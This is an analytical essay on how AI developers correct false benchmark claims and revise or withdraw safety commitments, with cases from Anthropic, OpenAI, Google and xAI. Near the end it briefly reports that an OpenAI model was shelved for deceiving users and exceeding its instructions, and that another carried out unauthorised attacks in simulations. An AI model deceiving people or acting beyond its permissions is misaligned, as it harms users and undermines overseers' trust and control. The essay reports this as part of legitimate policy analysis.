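The developer in the earlier example announced on 3 March that its model solved 90% of a coding benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 50 problems, and the announcement also described the model as ten points ahead of its nearest competitor, which had averaged 80% over ten runs.

The company's logs contain ten scores: 62, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 84 and 90. They average 74, with a standard deviation of about 8.4. The best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so luck alone would produce a top score of about 87. The announced 90% is therefore roughly the best result to expect from ten ordinary attempts by a model that averages 74%.

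The average is uncertain too. Its standard error is 8.4 divided by the square root of 10, or about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 68% to 80%. An outside evaluator then runs the released model ten times and gets an average of 70%. Chance could easily explain the four-point gap between this result and the company's average.

| | Announcement of 3 March | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 90% | 74% (the 90% is withdrawn) |
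| Runs | Not stated | Ten, from 62% to 90%, all published |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | 68% to 80% |
| Model tested | "Our new model" | The exact version, the same one that customers use |
| Outside result | None | 70%, average of ten runs |
| Comparison | Ten points ahead of the nearest competitor | Six points behind on average; the claim to lead is withdrawn |

For many customers the last row matters most. A firm that chose this model over the competitor's because of the ten-point lead may not care whether the model's true score is 74% or 70%. The company can truthfully say that the tests give no reason to think its model is better. It should not confidently claim that its model is behind, because both averages are uncertain and a six-point gap could be due to chance.

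If the evaluator had measured 55%, publishing the average would not have been enough. Chance would almost never produce a 19-point gap between two averages of ten runs each. The company would have to find out whether the evaluator had used the same model version, harness and questions. Until it knew, it should withdraw the 74% as well.

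## Changing or withdrawing a safety commitment

A safety commitment is about the future, unlike a benchmark score, which is right or wrong when the developer publishes it. Whether dropping a commitment is a breach depends on what the developer wrote and what it led others to expect.

### Promises, plans and forecasts

The developer in the earlier example, which promised an external evaluator a month with every new model, could have worded its statement in several ways.

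| Kind of statement | Example | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We will give the evaluator a month with every new model." | Releasing a model without the month, even for a good reason |
| Conditional promise | "We will give the evaluator a month unless a competitor has released a similar model untested." | Skipping the month when no competitor has done this |
| Plan open to revision | "We intend to give the evaluator a month, and will announce any change before we make it." | Skipping the month without an announcement |
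| Forecast | "We expect the evaluator to have about a month." | Not believing the forecast, or leaving it online after learning it was wrong |

A conditional promise gives outsiders little assurance if they cannot tell whether the condition holds. If the developer alone decides which models are "similar", it can abandon the promise whenever it likes.

The right to revise a safety commitment can also weaken it. Suppose a developer promises a month of testing before each release. The testing matters most when a delay would hurt the developer, such as when a competitor is about to launch. If the developer can rewrite its policy that same week, it has promised only to announce the change. Outsiders would still learn that they had lost a protection, but that is much less useful to them than the testing.

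Many people will hear about a commitment in a speech or a headline and never read the conditions. A condition should appear beside the promise, not in a footnote, if knowing about it would have significantly changed a reasonable reader's overall picture. US regulators use this test for accounting errors. A developer that knows people have misunderstood its promise, and benefits from their mistake, should correct them, because some may have acted on that mistake by taking a job at the company or deciding that the industry did not need a new law.

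### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). The more dangerous a model's abilities, the better the company had to protect it against theft and misuse. If its models outgrew its protections, Anthropic committed to delay releasing them or to "pause the scaling", that is, to pause work on making models more capable.

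Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval and after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but expected most changes to be small. It said it might loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. It would not count the effect of other companies' models when deciding how dangerous its own were, because the fact that those models posed a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

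The same document described Anthropic's internal forecasts of its models' capabilities as "not hard commitments". The company could have labelled the pause that way too, but it did the opposite. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting".

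The wording changed over the next three years.

| Version | Wording | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling" | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own |
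| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the industry | In most situations where careless rivals are close behind |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments do not cover | As in version 3.0 |

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the exception for rivals. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this broader exception to the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024. By then the promise had become conditional, although Anthropic still introduced it as a public commitment.

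### Why Anthropic dropped it, and what came instead

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In a post that day, Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models existed by the time they ended.

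Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company alone might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. RAND, a US research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

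Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that has to pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason to deny having reached it.

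Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It moved the stronger safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still promised to delay its most capable models, but only in two situations. One is when Anthropic clearly leads every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither applies if three companies are level and one of them is careless. Yet that is probably when a pause would be most expensive, and when outsiders would most want to know whether Anthropic would actually pause.

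Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which the company again said are not "hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times in under five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

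Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. The threshold now applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If progress held steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even if it estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

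Version 3.4 also cut the number of people who must see the complete Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, and Anthropic had pointed out that these employees could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. That concern is reasonable, but the change weakened a new check within months of its introduction.

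### An honest revision or a broken promise?

Anthropic had said from the beginning that the policy would change. It announced the new version, explained its reasons at length and did not lower any protection already in force. Earlier, after the policy's first year, it had disclosed that it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which might let less careful companies overtake it. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, say so and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints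 is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

The case that Anthropic broke a promise starts from its 2023 policy, under which difficulty building the later safeguards would have triggered a pause in training. In its post, Anthropic instead treats that difficulty as a reason to change the policy. A company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop training, even if it loses a lot by doing so. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it had recognised from the start that it would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would help. It did not tell readers in 2023 that the pause depended on this hope.

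Anthropic had also anticipated a competitive "race to the bottom" in 2023, and had refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Rivals may have turned out to be more numerous or less careful than it expected, but a promise that a company keeps only until rivals compete is conditional.

The footnote is the best defence against this charge, since anyone who read it knew from late 2024 that Anthropic might lower its safeguards. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change than others were, partly because of the footnote and partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, they say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it, and that some people lost trust in its commitments as a result. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and Williams and Freund worry that some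 will cite Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

The timing supports both sides. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it did not break a pause that had already begun. But one of the old thresholds was close. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had, however, voluntarily published a report on that kind of risk for the same model.

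On balance, Anthropic was fairly open about withdrawing a promise that it had encouraged people to rely on. Outsiders have some reason to believe its descriptions of its current practices, because it admitted something embarrassing that it could have kept quiet for longer, but they have less reason to believe its promises to make large sacrifices in the future. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company later decided to delay its next model. This shows that Anthropic will accept some delay without a rule requiring it, though a pause under the old policy could have lasted much longer than six weeks.

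*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. By then people were also arguing about other things, including a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026), so we can't tell from the criticism how much trust Anthropic lost because of the policy change alone.

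### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other developers have also dropped or missed commitments. The same questions apply to them: what the company wrote, who might have relied on it, how the company announced the change, and what it offered instead.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power, to this work over four years. The promise was specific enough that researchers deciding where to work had good reason to take it seriously. But OpenAI published neither the total nor a yearly schedule, so outsiders could not check its progress. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI could reply that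 it still had three years to keep the promise, which is why long-term promises need interim deadlines.

OpenAI handled a different commitment more carefully in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. It announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The condition for relaxing the requirements is therefore public, although OpenAI still decides whether it has been met.

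Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a US military project. The principles included a list of applications that Google "will not pursue", among them weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. In February 2025 it removed the list. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The post focused on the new principles, and journalists who compared the two texts reported that the list was gone. For an employee who had stayed because of the list, the change replaced a clear rule with a standard that Google would interpret for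 itself.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models "not currently in development". It said it planned to release a revised version "within three months". That was a plan and not a promise, but it came with a deadline that anyone could check. xAI missed it, and TechCrunch reported that the company's official channels had not acknowledged this. The revised framework appeared in August, after xAI had launched its Grok 4 model. A short note in May giving the reason and a new date would have cost xAI almost nothing.

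| Company | Original statement | Kind | Announcement of the change | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Promise, later conditional | Same day, with detailed reasons | Public goals, risk reports and narrower conditions for delay |
| OpenAI | 20% of its computing power to one safety problem | Promise without a schedule | No announced change to the figure when the team closed | Other teams took over the work |
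| Google | No weapons or abusive surveillance | Promise, with a general willingness to adapt | Same day, without a list of what it had removed | General standards |
| xAI | Revised framework within three months | Plan with a deadline | None when the deadline passed | The framework, about three months late |

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation of the four companies, but it may have lost more trust than xAI, from which people probably expected less. A detailed explanation also gives critics more to quote.

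### Scoring the White House commitments

Famous reversals attract attention because they are unusual or dramatic, so they cannot show how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this more systematically. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft and to report what their models could and could not do.

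The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

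Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9% instead, but only the lower figure fits the other results. This commitment had three questions, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. The only other two companies to score earned less than that, so they must have earned one each, which brings the total to 8 points, or 17%.

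These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company could have kept most of the others and still scored badly. Some secrecy about security is also justified, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights largely did not develop models.

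The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues did not use outside reports to check what companies had published. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them had no models that produced either. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two charities, although the encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for such steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard.

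The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. The scores also cover only the eight promises on the list. OpenAI had promised one team 20% of its computing power and closed that team during the period covered, but it still came first because that promise was not on the list.

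Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A company can avoid the charge of breaking a vague commitment because nobody can tell whether it has been kept. Wang and colleagues also suggest that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done.

### How to withdraw a commitment and keep faith

A developer that wants to change a safety commitment should announce the change before the commitment comes due. Suppose it has promised a month of testing and now thinks ten working days would be enough. If it says so in January, before it has begun training a model for release in June, outsiders can judge the argument on its merits. If it waits until May, when a competitor is about to launch, they will reasonably suspect that it changed its position because of the deadline.

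Anthropic's rule on notice has become slightly weaker. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to update the public text before a change took effect, whereas version 3.0 lets it publish the new text on the day the change takes effect. In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into force, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude attacks from some kinds of insider. It published the change and its reasons, but people who disagreed had little time to say so.

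The developer should publish the old and new texts side by side and label every difference, as in this invented example.

| Old text | New text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "We will give the evaluator a month with every new model." | "We will give the evaluator ten working days with every new model." | Weaker |
| "The evaluator may publish its findings." | "The evaluator may publish its findings." | Unchanged |
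| "We will delay the launch if the evaluator finds a serious risk." | None | Removed |
| None | "If the evaluator gets less time, we will say so in the launch post." | New |

Someone who read only the new text would see a reasonable testing policy and not notice that the promise to delay a launch was gone. As of May 2026, Anthropic's web page linked to marked comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. Marking every altered word in a complete rewrite would be of little use, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have worked better.

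The developer's stated reasons should include the unflattering ones. If it is cutting the month of testing because it is losing customers to a faster competitor, it should say so, since people will guess anyway. It should also say what would lead it to restore the commitment. Anthropic's argument about competition implies the company would accept stricter rules if they applied to everyone, and Williams and Freund think it should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it does.

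Outsiders need a chance to comment before the decision is final. The developer could publish a draft, accept comments for 30 days and then publish the main objections with its answers. It should especially seek comments from people who relied on the old promise, such as the evaluator and its own safety staff. Consultation that never changes anything is weak evidence of good faith, so the developer should show which comments altered the draft.

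Outsiders should be able to check the replacement commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, preserves the original wording of old goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, although Anthropic judged its own success. Williams and Freund suggest other replacements that would have been easy to offer, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of especially capable models.

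Finally, the developer should not suggest that nothing has changed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models that reached the level below. It recorded in the policy's change log for March 2025 that it had decided to drop this commitment. But on its web page, it described that month's changes as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to review the thresholds, but not the dropped one. Someone who read only the web page would have thought the policy had become stricter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which makes such changes harder to miss.

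This procedure works only for a commitment that has not yet come due. If the developer has already released a model without the month of testing, rewriting the policy does not undo the breach. The developer should admit that it broke the promise and explain why before proposing a new one.

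## Accepting costs: compensation, dismissals and legal liability

A developer that has admitted a breach can support its admission by giving up money, delaying a launch or dismissing a senior executive. This makes the admission more believable only if the sacrifice would be harder for a dishonest company than for an honest one.

### When a cost is evidence

Suppose the developer that published only its best run has corrected its score from 90% to 74%, and regaining its customers' trust is worth $50 million to it. It could give $20 million to charity, or it could promise its customers $100 million in refunds if an outside evaluator measures less than 68%. The chance of having to pay the refunds might be 5% if the company reported the new score honestly and 80% if it cheated again.

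| | Honest developer | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of renewed trust | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the donation | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gain from donating | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected cost of the refund promise | $5 million | $80 million |
| Gain from promising refunds | $45 million | −$30 million |

Both developers come out ahead by donating, so customers learn nothing from the donation. Only the honest one comes out ahead by promising refunds.

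A donation can still be some evidence of honesty if an honest company has more to gain from it than a dishonest one. A dishonest company that expects to be exposed within a year might value renewed trust at only $10 million, so it would lose money by giving away $20 million. Economists explain some lavish advertising the same way, since it pays only if buyers come back. But a donation is evidence of honesty only where exposure is likely. If nobody can check its scores, a dishonest company can expect to keep its customers' trust for as long as an honest one.

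The people who made the decision also have to bear the penalty. Shareholders pay most corporate fines, and an insurer may pay part of a settlement. If the managers who approved the false score keep their jobs and bonuses, the fine is weak evidence of how they will behave next time.

A cost can be worth imposing even if it reveals nothing about the company's character. Refunds help customers who bought the wrong product, and a large penalty gives even a dishonest company a reason to behave.

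### Penance and repentance

In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) reported four experiments on responses that go beyond words: penance, in which the offender accepts a punishment or loss, and regulation, in which the offender accepts controls on future behaviour. In the first three experiments, both could restore trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. In the fourth, apologies also worked through perceived repentance.

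This result is surprising for controls, because a good control on benchmark reporting would catch a false score whether or not the company felt sorry. If people judge controls mainly as signs of remorse, they may trust a company with a useless control as much as one with an effective control.

In the second experiment, people found signs of repentance more informative after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity. This is reasonable, because a company that has lied about a score may also lie about its regret. A developer that cheated will therefore get less trust for the same sacrifice than one that made a mistake. The developer that cheated would do better to spend its money on revealing facts, such as by publishing its logs or paying for new tests, than on a gesture of regret.

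### Donations and the next report

Companies that have falsified their accounts often try to repair their reputations. *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement* (Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal, 2014) used press releases to identify 1,765 actions that could improve a company's reputation. It covered 94 companies before and after a serious restatement of their accounts, and similar companies that had not restated. After the restatement, the restating companies took such actions more often than the comparison companies did, and their share prices rose more in response.

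Andrews (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, a summary of the research for Stanford's business school, reports that the companies had misstated their accounts intentionally. In the year after the restatement they made 898 announcements:

| Audience | Announcements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and lenders | 439 | 49% |
| Local communities | 216 | 24% |
| Customers | 189 | 21% |
| Employees | 54 | 6% |

The announcements for investors and lenders included new executives, better internal controls and changes to incentive pay. On average, an announcement raised the share price by about 2% after adjusting for market movements.

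Companies averaged nearly ten announcements each that year. Ten rises of 2% would compound to about 22%, which seems like a large effect for press releases. Companies may have saved these announcements for weeks when they had other good news, and those about to collapse probably made fewer of them.

DeHaan's explanation for the rise is that a company caught deceiving investors also makes its customers, employees and neighbours wonder whether it will cheat them next. A buyer of construction machinery may doubt that the manufacturer will honour its warranty. If the company reassures these people, it will probably earn more, which makes its shares worth more.

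That is a good reason to buy the shares, but it gives investors little reason to believe the accounts. Donating to a food bank does not make a company's accounting more accurate, and it costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one, so it does not help investors tell them apart. The company may not even lose money by donating. If it is worth $10 billion, a 2% rise in its share price adds $200 million to its value, which is 200 times the cost of a $1 million donation.

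Investors nevertheless seem to have believed the generous companies more, since share prices reacted more strongly to later earnings reports from the companies that took the most actions. Chakravarthy and colleagues found this link for actions aimed at communities, customers and employees as well as investors. Companies that had really reformed may also have given more, or the donations may have persuaded investors who had learned nothing new about the accounts. The price reaction measures only belief, so to find out which explanation is correct, researchers would need to check whether the companies that gave more later misstated their accounts less often.

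Companies behave similarly after other scandals. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) studied data breaches and 2,700 other events that damaged companies' reputations. Share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around these events. Companies then gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years, $7.4 million in total. For a company worth $10 billion, that total would be 5% to 7% of the $100 million to $150 million it would have lost in market value.

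Companies also increased their political contributions, especially if they depended on government contracts. After a data breach they improved their computer security, and when the breach had exposed employees' records, they raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker. Akey and colleagues conclude that companies rationally direct their efforts at whoever matters most to them. Better security and higher wages are stronger reasons to trust a company again than political contributions are, because better security makes another breach less likely and higher wages go to some of the people the company let down.

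### Compensating the right people

A false benchmark score mainly harms the customers who chose the model because of it. A refund or the right to end the contract early would help a firm that signed for a year because of a claimed ten-point lead, but a donation to a university would not.

Letting customers leave is also informative, because the cost depends on how good the model really is. Suppose the developer has 200 business customers who each owe it another $50,000. If they are happy with the model and only 5% leave, the offer costs $500,000. If the model is much worse than the developer still claims and 60% leave, the offer costs $6 million. A developer that knows its corrected score is also false will be reluctant to make the offer. Some customers will stay only because switching is expensive, so the developer should also offer to help them move.

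Compensation for a broken safety promise is harder to arrange. If a developer skips a promised month of testing and nothing goes wrong, no customer has a loss to claim, even though the public bore a risk it had not agreed to. The developer could instead delay the release until the evaluator has had the promised month to test the model or, if the model is already released, withdraw it for a month.

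### Dismissals

Companies often respond to a scandal by replacing the person in charge. *How firms respond to financial restatement* (Gomulya and Boeker, 2014) compared 352 US companies that restated their accounts between 2003 and 2006 with 352 similar companies that did not. Within two years, 110 of the restating companies had replaced their chief executives, compared with 56 of the others. The paper also cites an earlier study by Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, which found that 59% of restating companies replaced their chief executive or president within two years. That study also found that managers who lost their jobs after a restatement had worse job prospects than managers who left similar companies.

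A restatement, then, can do executives serious personal harm, and the risk of it may deter them from approving false figures. But most of that harm falls on the executive. For the company, a dismissal may be an easy way to look serious, particularly if the dismissed person did not make the decision. Nobody outside Meta could tell from the sidelining of its Llama 4 team whether the right people had been punished.

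Gomulya and Boeker also found that companies with larger restatements were more likely to hire someone who had already been a chief executive, had turned round a failing company or had a degree from an elite university such as Stanford or an Ivy League school. They were less likely to hire someone with a background in finance or accounting, although the problem was false accounts. The researchers suggest that these companies wanted to distance themselves from the subject of the scandal.

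Outsiders' reactions were no better matched to the problem. After severe restatements, hiring a chief executive with an elite degree was associated with a better share price reaction and with more positive and less negative press coverage, though analysts lowered their earnings forecasts slightly. Hiring one with a background in finance or accounting was also associated with a better share price reaction, but with lower forecasts and more negative coverage. Gomulya and Boeker note that elite education had the strongest effect across the widest range of audiences, though it was arguably among the least informative signs of whether the new chief executive could fix the problem.

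The samples were small, with only 36 new chief executives in the share price analysis and 84 in the press analysis. The researchers did not separate deliberate misstatements from mistakes, or test whether hiring these people repaired the companies' reputations. But the results are a reason for caution for any AI developer planning to replace a disgraced head of research with a famous scientist, because the appointment may improve press coverage without changing how the company chooses which test runs to publish.

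Outsiders learn more from a dismissal if the company explains which decision led to it, what the person knew at the time and who else approved the claim. The company should also disclose the terms of the departure. Colleagues will notice that an executive who leaves with a large payment and a good reference has faced little penalty for the breach.

### Recovering executives' pay

A company can also take back the money that executives earned from a false claim. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2022, companies listed on US stock exchanges must recover some executive pay after a restatement. Suppose a chief executive received a bonus of $2 million because the company reported a profit of $100 million, and would have received $1.2 million on the correct profit of $70 million. The company must recover the $800,000 difference, even if the chief executive did nothing wrong. It must recover any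 such excess pay from the previous three years, and it may not insure executives against the loss. The rule applies whether the company reissues its old accounts or quietly revises them, so executives can no longer protect their bonuses by arguing that an error only calls for a revision.

The rule applies only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price. If a developer pays its head of research a bonus because its model came first on a leaderboard, and later withdraws the score, the rule does not require the developer to recover the bonus.

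The developer could write a similar condition into its own contracts. Recipients would repay any bonus for a launch or a benchmark result if the company withdrew the result within three years. Agreeing to this before a launch would risk almost nothing for executives who expect their figures to hold up, but a lot for those who know the figures are inflated. Their agreement would therefore be a better signal than a pay cut after a scandal, which an executive may accept only to keep the job.

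### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

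Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This cost the company revenue because those staff could have been improving products, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

The delay gained the public little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. The forecast estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks, so most of that time was not lost. In a measure that attracted less attention, Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting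 14 days before using a new model to develop its successors. If it kept doing this throughout the period of fastest progress, the forecasters expected the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

The forecast measures what the public gained, which is different from what Anthropic lost. If competitors carried on, a delay could cost a company billions and still barely postpone the danger. But the estimate was low because research continued, which also suggests that Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress.

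Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86% on the day the delay was announced, adding about $190 billion to its value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Some analysts thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. But the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which may have attracted bargain hunters. Other technology shares also rose, including Alphabet (7.4%) and the security company Cloudflare (11.9%). The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay, but it is hard to argue that they saw the delay as a heavy loss.

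The delay itself has other possible explanations. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Better security also protects Anthropic's property from theft, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused to install it. Outsiders could test these explanations if they saw the original training schedule and a record of how Anthropic used its computers in those weeks.

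Amodei claims more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. One delay is some evidence that Anthropic will put safety ahead of speed when that takes weeks, but it can't settle the argument, because a developer that would accept a six-week delay might not accept a year-long one.

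### OpenAI's shelved model

Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

The decision became public the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the company did not lose everything it had spent on the model, because it planned to build later versions on the same base. It also had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

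Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a stunt to make the technology seem powerful. That explanation is weak, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A better explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Businesses do not want software that deceives them or acts without permission, and they might sue if it caused damage. A developer with no interest in public safety could have cancelled it for those reasons.

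The cancellation shows that a bad result in OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, which outsiders previously had to take on trust, but not how bad a result has to be. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If OpenAI had published its minimum test scores before testing both models, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard to each.

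Neither company adopted a rule that would require it to make a similar sacrifice again. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such a rule would better protect people who could be harmed by the next model than ad hoc decisions would.

### When the law imposes the cost

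On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate cases. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Florida had filed a similar case in June. OpenAI replied that it had already built in protections for children and would keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

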